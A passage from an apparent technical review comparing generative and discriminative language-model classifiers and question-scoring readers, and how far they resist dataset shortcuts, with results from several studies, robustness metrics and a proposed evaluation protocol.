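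In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Min and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to classification, where the candidates are just the labels. To decide whether the review "A three-hour cinema master class" is positive, a discriminative method measures how probable "It was great" is after the review. The generative method instead measures how probable the review is after "It was great" and after "It was terrible". Min and colleagues gave every label the same prior probability.

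The comparison of the two methods used eleven datasets and GPT-2 Large, an early language model, with its weights unchanged. The prompt contained 16 labelled examples, and in the generative version the label came first in each example. Each method ran 20 times per dataset, once for each combination of four label wordings and five samples of examples. The worst-case accuracy in the table, which differs from worst-group accuracy, is the lowest accuracy among each dataset's 20 runs, averaged over the datasets.

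| Method, with 16 examples in the prompt | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 38.5 | 29.1 |
| Discriminative, calibrated | 48.8 | 36.9 |
| Generative | 58.9 | 50.8 |

Calibration divides a label's probability by its probability after an empty input, which corrects for phrases the model gives higher probability regardless of the text. This closed half of the gap in average accuracy. Min and colleagues narrowed the gap further by showing the calibrated model one example at a time and multiplying the resulting probabilities. Average accuracy was then 55.8%, and worst-case accuracy was 43.6%. The generative classifier was still more accurate on average, mostly because its accuracy varied less. In its best runs, the calibrated discriminative classifier usually did better.

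Min and colleagues suggest that having to predict every word of the input strengthens the training signal when data are scarce. That cannot account for the results in the table, since these methods involve no training. A simpler explanation is that the probability of a short label phrase depends heavily on its wording, whereas the review stays the same whichever label the model is scoring.

Their other experiments do involve some training. Prompt tuning keeps the language model fixed and trains only a few artificial input vectors. With 16 examples, the generative version averaged 61.7% and the discriminative one 48.4%. Retraining the discriminative model's output layer instead raised its average to 57.7%, and this method clearly beat generative prompt tuning on two tasks that differ a lot from ordinary language modelling. In a follow-up on four datasets, it also had the higher average with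 64 examples. With all the training data, discriminative prompt tuning beat generative prompt tuning too. The generative advantage is thus limited to small datasets, which is also where one would expect it if modelling the input merely smooths a classifier's predictions.

One of these experiments comes close to testing an artifact. Min and colleagues removed one label from the training examples, so on a two-label task a model could fit every example by always giving the same answer. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, all the trained discriminative models scored about 50%, the score from always giving one answer, while generative prompt tuning scored 85.5%. But generative prompt tuning used a fixed, equal prior for the two labels, so it could not learn label frequencies, and the result is only weak evidence about shortcuts in the text. GQA learns its prior from the data, so it would not have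 this protection.

Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *Gen-Z*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, tried to make the method less sensitive to wording without using any examples. They describe each label in a full sentence that can include the source or subject of the text, such as "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race". ChatGPT supplied 20 paraphrases of each description, which the researchers checked by hand. A label's score is the sum of the text's probabilities under several of these descriptions:

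score(y) = Σⱼ p(x|zⱼ),

where x is the text and z₁, z₂ and so on are the descriptions of label y. The label with the highest score wins. Accuracy levelled off at between six and ten descriptions.

With the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, Gen-Z scored highest on 14 of 17 datasets among methods that used no examples. On SST-2, its macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the labels) was 91.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across choices of descriptions. A generative classifier with one description scored 87.1, and its calibrated discriminative counterpart scored 75.7. Leaving the source of the text out of the description lowered the one-description generative classifier's score to 80.0. Using several descriptions did not consistently help the discriminative methods.

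Kumar and colleagues also found that results from prompts with examples varied much more than Gen-Z's. On news articles, an ordinary discriminative prompt with examples scored 68.4 with a standard deviation of 9.9, while Gen-Z scored 77.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Gen-Z is more stable partly because it has no examples to choose, and a better-calibrated prompt with examples scored higher, at 81.5. Stability under rewording also doesn't establish resistance to artifacts, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut may make the same mistake under every wording.

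Neither study covers question answering. Min and colleagues note that a generative model is harder to use when the prior is not simple, and suggest a separate prior like GQA's. Kumar and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, because they consider that training mainly discriminative. Most chatbots are instruction-tuned, so these findings may not apply to them.

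### Question scoring with recent language models

An ordinary language model reads from left to right, and in most text a question comes before its answer. Computing the probability of a question given its answer therefore reverses the usual order. Two studies from 2025 avoid this by training models that read from right to left, so they process the answer first and then predict the question backwards.

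Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, trained pairs of models with two or eight billion parameters on the same text, one forward and one in reverse. On eleven multiple-choice benchmarks, the forward model scored each option given the question, and the reverse model scored the question given each option. The reverse models did better on four benchmarks and worse on the other seven, and this split held for both sizes and for two sets of training text. Among the larger models, reversing the direction raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 39.2% to 45.0% but lowered it from 71.6% to 49.2% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

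The reverse models usually did best without the answer prior. Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models estimate this prior badly, because wordings with the same meaning, such as "dog" and "puppy", have to share probability. Leaving it out treats all options as equally likely, which is also reasonable for multiple-choice tests because test writers try to make every option plausible. It would be a poor assumption for spans in a paragraph, since most spans are not plausible answers to any question.

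To find out when the reverse direction fails, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch to multiply numbers of up to four digits. Given four possible products, the forward model chose the right one 99.8% of the time. The reverse model, which scored the two factors given each product, did so 59.7% of the time. The difficulty seems to have been the division itself, rather than the fact that several pairs of factors can have the same product, because accuracy rose only to 60.9% when the researchers supplied one factor, which fully determined the other. A question-scoring model may likewise fail because working back from answer to question is the harder computation, even though exact probabilities would always favour the right answer.

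The reverse model can also check answers that another model has written. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a forward model write 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, and ranked them with a combined score. If x is the problem and y a solution, the score is

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the reverse model. By Bayes' rule, this equals log p(y|x) − λ log p(y) plus a constant. The score therefore marks down solutions that would be probable whatever the problem, a broader version of the calibration that helped discriminative prompts.

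With QwenMath, this raised accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems from 78.0%, for the model's single default solution, to 80.8%. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more problems. Yin and colleagues compared their score only with the default solution and with a random choice among the 64 solutions. Since the score includes the forward model's own probability, some of the gain might remain without the reverse model. Their proof that the score penalises faulty reasoning assumes that a faulty solution makes the problem less probable, which is the point in doubt.

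The computation required is similar to GQA's. Yin and colleagues run the reverse model once per solution, or 64 times per problem, and estimate that each run takes about as much computation as a forward pass. For questions about a paragraph, an ordinary left-to-right transformer could save computation by processing the paragraph once and reusing the result for every candidate. But the paragraph's encoding would then not depend on the answer, and GQA lost 4.6 EM points when its encoding didn't.

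Search engines rank documents with a method similar to question scoring. *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (2025) describes a common version that scores a document by the average log probability of the query's words given that document. The discriminative alternative is to ask the model for a relevance label. Scores of this kind require access to the model's probabilities. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this largely restricts them to open models, because commercial services may not provide the full probabilities.

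*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes FLIP, a method that has a model write the instruction that most likely led to a given response. A prompt like this works even when a service returns only text. But a single reconstructed instruction does not give the probability of the original, and a good answer may fit several questions.

This recent work does little to settle the artifact question. Zhang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues report accuracy on standard benchmarks without separating the questions a shortcut gets right from those it gets wrong. Yin and colleagues also say they have not established how reliable the reverse model's scores are on unfamiliar kinds of responses. The models in this work learned mostly from general text, whereas Lewis and Fan's claim concerns what a model learns from a flawed question-answering dataset. Testing that claim with a modern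 language model would require training it on such a dataset in both directions and comparing the two versions on questions where the shortcut fails.

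## Setting up a fair comparison

If a question-scoring model and a discriminative model are trained on the same flawed dataset, and the question-scoring model does better where the shortcut fails, its training objective may be the reason. But it may also be larger, have been pretrained on more text, or be more accurate on all kinds of questions. Lewis and Fan's comparisons don't rule out these explanations, because their discriminative readers differed from GQA in design as well as in training.

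### Matching the models

The closest possible comparison fits one family of models in two ways. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, call this a generative-discriminative pair, and their main example is naive Bayes and logistic regression. Both classifiers add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes computes its weights from counts of how often each feature occurs with each label, while logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the label.

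Neural networks rarely match so exactly, but Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, came fairly close for text classification. Their discriminative classifier used the BERT architecture, with 110 million parameters, and their generative classifier used GPT-2's, with 137 million. They also tested a diffusion model, which learns to restore masked words and has about 160 million parameters. Enlarging the BERT-based models to that size did not change their performance.

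Kasa and colleagues trained every model from scratch, as Li and colleagues had done. Starting from pretrained weights could have given the generative classifier an advantage, since GPT-2's pretraining already teaches it to predict text word by word. BERT and GPT-2 were also pretrained on different text. But the results may not apply to pretrained models, which most people use. Researchers who want to study those can start the generative and discriminative versions from the same pretrained weights.

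Using the same network for both objectives can also be unfair, because a network designed to generate questions, like GQA's, may do badly with discriminative training alone. Each objective therefore needs its own tuning. Kasa and colleagues searched the same range of learning rates and batch sizes for both classifiers, but trained the discriminative one for 30 passes through the data and the generative one for up to 100.

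They also trained the GPT-2 network with the label after the text. This version learns p(x) × p(y|x), so it predicts every word of the text without using the label. The equivalent for question answering would learn p(q|c) × p(a|q,c). If it resisted shortcuts as well as a question-scoring model does, the benefit would come from learning to predict questions at all, and predicting them from the answer would be unnecessary.

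### Checkpoints, seeds and baselines

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and researchers should choose one using only in-distribution data. If they choose the checkpoint with the best out-of-distribution score, that score no longer shows how the model performs on unfamiliar data. For a question-scoring model, it also makes sense to choose by answer accuracy rather than by loss, because most of the loss measures how well the model predicts questions.

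The same rule applies to other settings. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) chose the checkpoints of their ordinary models by the loss on SQuAD, but tuned some settings of their debiasing methods on AdversarialQA, one of their three out-of-distribution test sets. They tuned these settings for a single artifact and reused them for five others. With LearnedMixin, which trains a model to complement a second one that exploits the artifact, the average F1 on the three sets fell by 1.3 points for the artifact used in tuning and by 3.6 to 8.2 for the others. Tuning could easily account for a difference of a few points, though some artifacts may simply be harder to remove.

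Random starting weights and the order of the training examples also affect the result. Kasa and colleagues ran every combination of nine datasets, seven training-set sizes, three model sizes and five methods with three seeds, totaling 2,835 runs. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) reports one run per fine-tuned model, although repeated runs of one of its models differed little in robustness on average. It would be risky to rely on a single run when studying shortcuts. Few training examples show what to do where a shortcut fails, so two runs that agree on ordinary questions may disagree on questions where the shortcut fails.

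A comparison also needs baselines that ignore the question. For GQA this is the answer prior alone, and for a discriminative reader it is a copy trained with the questions removed. If such a baseline gets 30% on a new test set and GQA beats the discriminative reader there by three points, a better answer prior could explain the whole difference. Comparing the two models on the questions that the baseline gets wrong would help rule this out.

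### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy, which Kirichenko and colleagues used for the bird pictures, works with any division of the test data into groups:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / examples in g).

In question answering, the groups could be questions where the shortcut leads to the right answer, questions where it leads to a wrong one, and questions where it favours no answer.

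For example, suppose the shortcut works for 900 of 1,000 test questions and misleads on the other 100. Model A correctly answers 95% of the first group and 50% of the second, and model B correctly answers 92% and 65%. Model A has the higher average, 90.5% against 89.3%, but model B has the higher worst-group accuracy. With only 100 questions in the smaller group, both worst-group figures have a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the test set needs more questions on which the shortcut misleads.

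This measure requires researchers to know the artifact in advance. It also doesn't separate resistance to the shortcut from general accuracy, since a more accurate model will tend to do better in every group.

### Effective robustness

A raw out-of-distribution score has the same problem. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on changed data and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the changed data but loses almost three times as much.

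They propose to measure effective robustness, the out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what the in-distribution accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

Here β is a curve fitted to ordinary models. Suppose discriminative models follow the line OOD = 0.9 × ID − 20. A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy should then score 0.9 × 80 − 20 = 52% out of distribution. If a question-scoring model with that accuracy scores 58%, it has 6 points of effective robustness.

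By the same line, a discriminative model with 90% in-distribution accuracy should score 61%. Its raw score would be higher than the question-scoring model's, even though it would have no effective robustness. Comparing raw scores could therefore hide some of GQA's robustness, because GQA was less accurate than the best readers on ordinary questions.

But effective robustness alone doesn't make a model useful. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that a method causes. In the invented example, it would be 58 − 61 = −3 points for someone who could use the stronger discriminative model instead. They found a larger conflict between the two measures among image classifiers trained to withstand small deliberate changes to their input. On similar frames from the same video, these classifiers had 6.7 points of effective robustness on average,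 but the training lowered one common architecture's accuracy on the difficult frames by 8.5 points.

To fit the line, researchers need discriminative models with a range of accuracies, including some about as accurate as the question-scoring model. Taori and colleagues fit the line to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, because the relation is closer to linear on that scale. Similar lines exist for question answering. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) tested SQuAD models on new questions about other kinds of text and reports fitted lines 3.8 F1 points below equal performance for New York Times articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews. People scored well above the lines, so the drop is not entirely due to harder questions.

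Accuracy on a shifted test set also does not always rise linearly with accuracy on the original one. Taori and colleagues tested image classifiers on images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance, but among more accurate networks, scores rose steeply. A question set built from a discriminative reader's mistakes could likewise put similar readers at a disadvantage, and a question-scoring model might look robust only because it makes different mistakes.

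### Training-set size

The amount of training data can decide which objective looks better. Ng and Jordan proved that with unlimited data, logistic regression has an error no higher than that of naive Bayes, provided it is trained to minimise classification errors directly. This is because it finds the best linear classifier, and naive Bayes is itself a linear classifier. But naive Bayes may get close to its own error floor, which is often higher, with far fewer examples. With n features, it can need on the order of log n examples, compared with n for logistic regression. At those rates, going from 100 features to 10,000 would roughly double the number of examples naive Bayes needs and multiply the number logistic regression needs by about 100.

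Naive Bayes learns quickly because it estimates the frequency of each feature separately. The chance that a given estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a few more examples are enough to estimate many more features accurately. Fast learning also requires that errors in the estimates rarely change the predicted label, which is plausible when most features are informative. Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes with logistic regression on 15 datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. The results largely followed the theory, although on a few datasets, mainly small ones, logistic regression never caught up.

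*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the theory to more than two classes. In *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, Xue and Titterington (2008) used further experiments and simulations to challenge the claim that there are two distinct regimes.

For transformers, Kasa and colleagues found that the pattern depends on model size. Their training sets ranged from 128 examples to the full dataset. With one layer, all the models performed close to chance when data were scarce, and only the discriminative classifier kept improving as the data increased. With twelve layers, the generative classifier and the diffusion model beat the discriminative one on small training sets, but their advantage shrank with more data. On the full datasets, the best twelve-layer model was one trained to fill in masked words, including the label.

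Kasa and colleagues also tested how well the models tolerate noise. They removed a growing share of the words in the test texts, or replaced them with random ones, and recorded the share at which the F1 score had fallen 10% from its peak. The table gives this share in per cent, averaged over the datasets, for models trained on all the data.

| Model | Removed, 12 layers | Removed, 6 layers | Replaced, 12 layers | Replaced, 6 layers |
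|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 51.1 | 47.8 | 32.2 | 37.8 |
| Generative, label first | 37.8 | 46.7 | 28.9 | 30.0 |
| GPT-2 network, label last | 46.7 | 51.1 | 22.2 | 21.1 |
| Masked words | 34.4 | 46.7 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Diffusion | 54.4 | 53.3 | 35.6 | 34.4 |

The generative classifier tolerated less noise than the discriminative one in all four tests. The diffusion model did better, probably because it is trained to recover damaged text, but it predicts the label by filling in a blank and never compares p(x|y) across labels. These results are evidence against any general claim that generative classifiers are more robust, but weak evidence about artifacts, because random words do not consistently favour a wrong label. Kasa and colleagues say their findings may not hold when the test data come from a different distribution.

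Training-set size also changes how many counterexamples to a shortcut the model sees. If a shortcut works for 95% of examples, a training set of 128 contains about six counterexamples, while one of 4,096 contains about 205. A model can easily memorise six exceptions, so a result at one size may not hold at another.

Plotting out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy only partly solves this problem. For image classifiers, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that training on a random subset of the same data changes accuracy but not effective robustness. But Awadalla and colleagues found that the effective robustness of GPT models fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

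### Test sets that share the artifact

Testing a model on out-of-distribution data measures its resistance to an artifact only if the artifact is absent or reversed in that data. Mikula and colleagues point out that two datasets may share an artifact because researchers collected them in similar ways or used annotators with similar backgrounds. A model that relies on the artifact could then score well on both.

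They therefore measure reliance on a named artifact directly. One of their artifacts is the tendency of answers to appear near words from the question. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the feature for every test question. Here it is the number of words between the answer and the nearest question word.
2. Split the questions at a threshold. For this feature it was seven words, which put 1,651 of SQuAD's 10,570 validation questions in the harder group.
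3. Draw 800 questions at random from each group and compute the model's EM score. Repeat this 100 times.
4. Find the range that contains the middle 95% of each group's scores. The gap between the two ranges is the prediction bias, which is zero if they overlap.

They try many thresholds and keep the one that gives the largest gap. One group may simply contain harder questions, so they also apply the procedure to the answers of SQuAD's human annotators. The table shows some of the results, all measured in EM points on SQuAD questions. The last column is the average over seven features.

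| Who answered | Answer length | Distance to question words | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 12.5 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 11.6 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on AdversarialQA | 12.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on TriviaQA | 43.2 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| People | 13.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

People also do worse on long answers, so most of that gap seems to reflect difficulty. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for the effect of distance to the question words, because distance hardly affects people but lowers BERT-Base's score by at least 8.6 points. RoBERTa-Base, which was trained on more text than BERT-Base, and RoBERTa-Large, which is a bigger model, both had a smaller average gap. This is another reason to match pretraining and size.

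The model trained on TriviaQA had learned the same shortcuts as the SQuAD model, most of them more strongly. This helps to explain an odd result with confidence regularisation, a debiasing method that makes a model less confident on examples where the artifact helps. When Mikula and colleagues used it against the word-distance artifact, average F1 on the three out-of-distribution sets rose by 2.8 points, but the gap for that artifact grew by 1.1 points, so the higher scores must have come from something other than reduced reliance on the artifact.

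A smaller gap between the easier and harder groups can also be misleading, because it may come from a lower score on the easier group. LearnedMixin reduced BERT-Base's gap for answer length from 12.5 to 0.9 points, but the harder group's score rose by only 1.4 points, while the easier group's fell by about ten. Mikula and colleagues therefore report the harder group's score alongside the gap.

A follow-up study suggests which test sets reveal reliance on shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked ten SQuAD-trained models by their accuracy on various datasets and by their average reliance on five shortcuts. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. SQuAD's own validation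 set reached 0.70, so testing on NaturalQuestions was less informative about these shortcuts than an ordinary in-distribution test. With ten models, the difference between 0.81 and 0.70 amounts to only two or three pairs in a different order, but the much lower values for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are hard to dismiss.

### A short protocol

1. Name the artifact and write a rule that detects it. Before training, divide the test questions into those where the shortcut helps, those where it misleads and those where it is uninformative.
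2. Train both models on the same examples, with the same pretraining or none and similar parameter counts. Give each the same tuning budget.
3. Add a model that learns p(q|c) × p(a|q,c), a discriminative model with a loss designed to reduce shortcuts, and baselines that ignore the question.
4. Train at several dataset sizes, with at least three seeds for each. Keep the share of counterexamples fixed and report their number.
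5. Choose checkpoints and settings by in-distribution answer accuracy. Leave the out-of-distribution sets until every choice is final.
6. Report accuracy in every group, including the worst, with margins of error that cover both seeds and test questions. If the groups come from a threshold, use the same one for all models and compare the gap with that of people.
7. Fit a line to discriminative models of varying accuracy. Report effective robustness beside the raw scores, and check that the question-scoring model also improves on the best discriminative alternative.
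8. Credit the training objective only if the advantage appears where the shortcut misleads or is uninformative, holds across seeds, and does not come from losing accuracy where the shortcut helps.

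## Training on data with a known shortcut

A direct way to test Lewis and Fan's claim is to train both kinds of model on data where a known shortcut works and test them on data where it fails. Three studies have done this with text, and their conclusions conflict. Lewis and Fan found a large advantage for their question-scoring model, and Li and colleagues found one for a generative text classifier. But *Generative vs Discriminative* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) found that generative text classifiers relied on shortcuts more than discriminative ones did. Kasa also led the 2025 study of training-set size and noise.

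The three designs differ in severity. In Lewis and Fan's experiment, the shortcut works for every training question but is uninformative at test time. In the other two studies, it works for only some training examples and can point to the wrong label at test time.

### One candidate in training, several at test

Lewis and Fan built three training sets from SQuAD, in which the answers were all numbers, all dates or all people. They kept a question only if its paragraph contained a single item of that type. The Bond question would qualify for the set on people, because Michael G. Wilson is the only person its paragraph names. The matching test questions had answers of the same type, but their paragraphs contained several candidates. Each set had roughly 1,000 questions.

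This shortcut is even easier than matching "Which Bond producer" to a producer. Every answer in a set has the same type, so a model can fit the training data without using the question, for example by always picking the only number. The table shows exact match (EM) on the test questions.

| Method | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate of the right type | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
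| First candidate of the right type | 29.4 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| GQA's answer prior alone | 37.2 | 35.6 | 32.6 |
| BiDAF | 33.0 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| QANet | 32.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| GQA | 58.5 | 64.7 | 53.1 |

The two discriminative readers, BiDAF and QANet, scored about as well as methods that ignore the question. GQA beat the better reader by 23 to 25 points on each set and its own prior by 21 to 29 points, so its decoder was using the question. With 1,000 test questions, the margin of error on each score is about three points, far too small to explain these differences.

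The top row looks like a mistake, because Lewis and Fan report the same EM and the same F1 for all three types, which is very unlikely for three different test sets. A mistake there would matter little, since picking the first candidate is a stronger baseline.

GQA's design is well suited to resisting this particular shortcut. During generative training, the answer is already marked for the decoder, so its task is just as hard when the paragraph contains only one number. The shortcut makes only the answer prior's task easy. At test time, the prior divides its probability among the several numbers, and the model uses the words of the question to choose between them. A discriminative reader has no separate component that is unaffected by the shortcut.

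Lewis and Fan credit the result to training the model to explain the whole question. That may be right, but the experiment leaves at least four other explanations open.

The most obvious difference between the models is pretraining. GQA uses language models that had already learned from Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's paragraphs, whereas BiDAF and QANet do not. This could matter much more with only 1,000 training questions than with the full dataset. The version of BiDAF with pretrained word vectors would have been the natural baseline, but it was not included.

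Ng and Jordan's theory suggests that a small training set may also favour generative models whether or not it contains a shortcut. Training all three models on 1,000 questions whose paragraphs contain several candidate answers would test this. If GQA still led by 15 points, only the remaining ten or so points of its original lead could be due to the shortcut.

It is also unclear which training stage helped, because Lewis and Fan give no score on the biased sets for GQA without discriminative fine-tuning. The generative stage probably helped more, since fine-tuning had no second candidate of the right type to contrast with the answer, but this is a guess.

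Finally, GQA may have replaced one shortcut with another. Its copying mechanism may favour the candidate closest to the question's words, a shortcut that Mikula and colleagues measured in other SQuAD models. This rule would distinguish between the candidates in many test paragraphs, but none of Lewis and Fan's baselines uses it. If a baseline using this rule scored 50%, GQA's result would be much less impressive.

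### A class token in front of the text

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to text classification with very little machinery. A language model normally begins each text with a special start symbol. They replaced this symbol with one of several class tokens, one per label, and trained the model as usual to predict the text. To classify a new text, the model reads it once with each class token in front, and the label that makes the text most probable wins:

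log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ|y,x₁…xᵢ₋₁).

The model never predicts the class token itself, so the rule treats all labels as equally common.

They tested this on CivilComments, a set of about 450,000 comments on online articles. People labeled each comment as toxic or not and marked whether it mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on data that differs from their training data, explains that toxicity classifiers can learn to associate mentions of some identities with toxicity. The standard test divides the comments for each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 overlapping groups, and reports accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

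| Training objective, same network | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| p(x) and p(y\|x), with the label last | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| p(x\|y), with the label first | 79.8 | 61.4 |

These three models share an architecture and a parameter count, so this comparison is much better controlled than Lewis and Fan's. Judging by the middle row, learning to predict text is not enough to help. Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from predicting the text given the label.

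The size of the benefit depends on the discriminative baseline, however. A separate discriminative encoder scored 53.3% on the worst group with ordinary training and 58.1% when the researchers sampled the two labels equally often during training. With equal sampling, its overall accuracy was 90.1%. The generative classifier scored 3.3 points higher than this second version on the worst group but 10.3 points lower overall. On four image benchmarks, Li and colleagues' diffusion-based generative classifiers also beat every discriminative baseline on the changed data or the worst group, by up to 46.5 points on Waterbirds.

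### Rare labels and identity cues

The overall accuracy of 79.8% for Li and colleagues' generative classifier is surprisingly low. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, report that 88.7% of the training comments are non-toxic. If the test comments have a similar mix, a program that always answers "non-toxic" would score almost nine points higher than the classifier. Even if the classifier got every toxic comment wrong, it would also have to label about a tenth of the non-toxic ones toxic to score as low as 79.8%.

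The identity cue is weak by comparison. Idrissi and colleagues found that 16.4% of training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of other comments. Their counts imply that 58% of toxic comments and 38% of non-toxic ones mention an identity. A mention therefore multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 1.5, which adds 0.43 nats to the log-odds. The rarity of toxic comments lowers the log-odds by 2.06 nats. A classifier's ability to catch the toxic comments in a group may depend more on how it handles this base rate than on the identity.

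A hypothetical classifier shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose it ignores identities and gives each comment a toxicity score. The scores of toxic and non-toxic comments follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart. If the classifier takes the base rate into account, it labels 92.3% of all comments correctly but catches only 48.8% of the toxic ones. If it treats the labels as equally common, it labels 84.1% of each class correctly. Only the threshold for calling a comment toxic has changed, yet the shift resembles the one in Li and colleagues' results, where overall accuracy fell by 12 points and worst-group accuracy rose by 26.

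The experiment with the label last doesn't rule this explanation out, because a model that predicts the label after the text also learns how rare toxic comments are. Equal sampling should remove the effect of the base rate, and it did improve the discriminative encoder, but an overall accuracy of 90.1% suggests that some of the effect remained. Idrissi and colleagues observed that the benefit of reweighting can fade over long training, and Li and colleagues trained their encoder for 100 passes through the data. A cleaner control would subtract the 2.06 nats from the discriminative model's log odds at test time.

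The same doubt applies to the claim of effective robustness on this dataset, because moving the threshold also raises worst-group accuracy above the level expected from overall accuracy.

According to *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), good worst-group accuracy on CivilComments implies that a model doesn't tend to use identity as a sign of toxicity. The converse is false, because a program that always answers "non-toxic" ignores identity but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

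For comparison with the 61.4%, Idrissi and colleagues' pretrained BERT reached 61.3% on the worst group with ordinary training and 67.5% with equal sampling. Pretraining gave these models an advantage, and the researchers chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the ordinary models lost 15.6 points on average across four datasets. So the choice of checkpoint alone can matter more than most differences between training methods.

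Li and colleagues measured gradients on the same dataset to test the saturation argument directly. They computed the size of each example's gradient over all of the network's weights, and compared the majority of comments with toxic comments about Black people. In the discriminative model, the gradient on the majority soon vanished, and the gradient on these toxic comments started high and then decayed as well. In the generative classifier, the two groups had similar gradients that rose slightly throughout training.

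The discriminative curves match what the saturation argument predicts. But if comments about Black people follow the overall pattern, the identity cue points towards the right label in the group that Li and colleagues call the minority. These comments are harder for the model to classify because toxic comments are rare. The measurement therefore shows that a discriminative model fits the common label first, but is weaker evidence of whether the model relies on the identity cue.

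### Why the advantage reverses when the core feature is noisy

To understand their results, Li and colleagues studied an artificial problem with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has three kinds of input:

- a core feature, which follows a bell curve centred on y with standard deviation σ;
- a shortcut, which equals y × B in 90% of examples and −y × B in the rest, where B is its size;
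- about a thousand noise inputs that have nothing to do with the label.

At σ = 0.15, the core feature alone separates the labels almost perfectly. The discriminative model was logistic regression with no penalty on large weights. The generative model was linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to the examples with each label, using the same spread for both.

The generative classifier and logistic regression had similar overall accuracy, but the generative classifier did much better on examples where the shortcut misleads. It put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples, and it also gave more weight to the noise. When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression, both overall and on examples where the shortcut misleads.

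The log odds explain much of this. If a feature has mean m under one label and −m under the other, and variance v within each label, linear discriminant analysis counts a value x as evidence of

2mx/v nats.

For the core feature, m is 1 and v is σ². At its typical value of 1, the feature contributes 2/0.15² = 88.9 nats when σ is 0.15, but only 2/0.6² = 5.6 nats when σ is 0.6. For the shortcut, m is 0.8B and v is 0.36B², so at x = B it contributes 4.4 nats in both cases. B cancels, so enlarging the shortcut does not increase this classifier's reliance on it, though it can increase a discriminative classifier's.

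When the two features conflict, the core feature therefore outweighs the shortcut by 88.9 to 4.4 in the first case, but by only 5.6 to 4.4 in the second. The second margin is so small that random variation in the core feature often reverses the result. Even with unlimited training data, the generative classifier would get only 63% of the conflicting examples right at σ = 0.6.

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the generative classifier's tendency to give more weight to consistent features, which counts against the core feature once it is noisy. A second cause is that the classifier overweights the shortcut. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time should count for 2.2 nats, but the generative classifier gives it 4.4 because it fits a bell curve to a feature that takes only two values. Logistic regression doesn't assume a bell curve, so it can learn the correct weight from enough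 data. It would then get 84% of the conflicting examples right, and 97.5% of all examples, compared with 96.2% for the generative classifier.

At σ = 0.15 the wrong assumption does no harm, because 4.4 nats is small compared with 88.9. It does harm only when the core feature is weak. The toy problem therefore supports a narrower claim than the title *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*: generative classifiers avoid shortcuts when the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut and the model describes both accurately.

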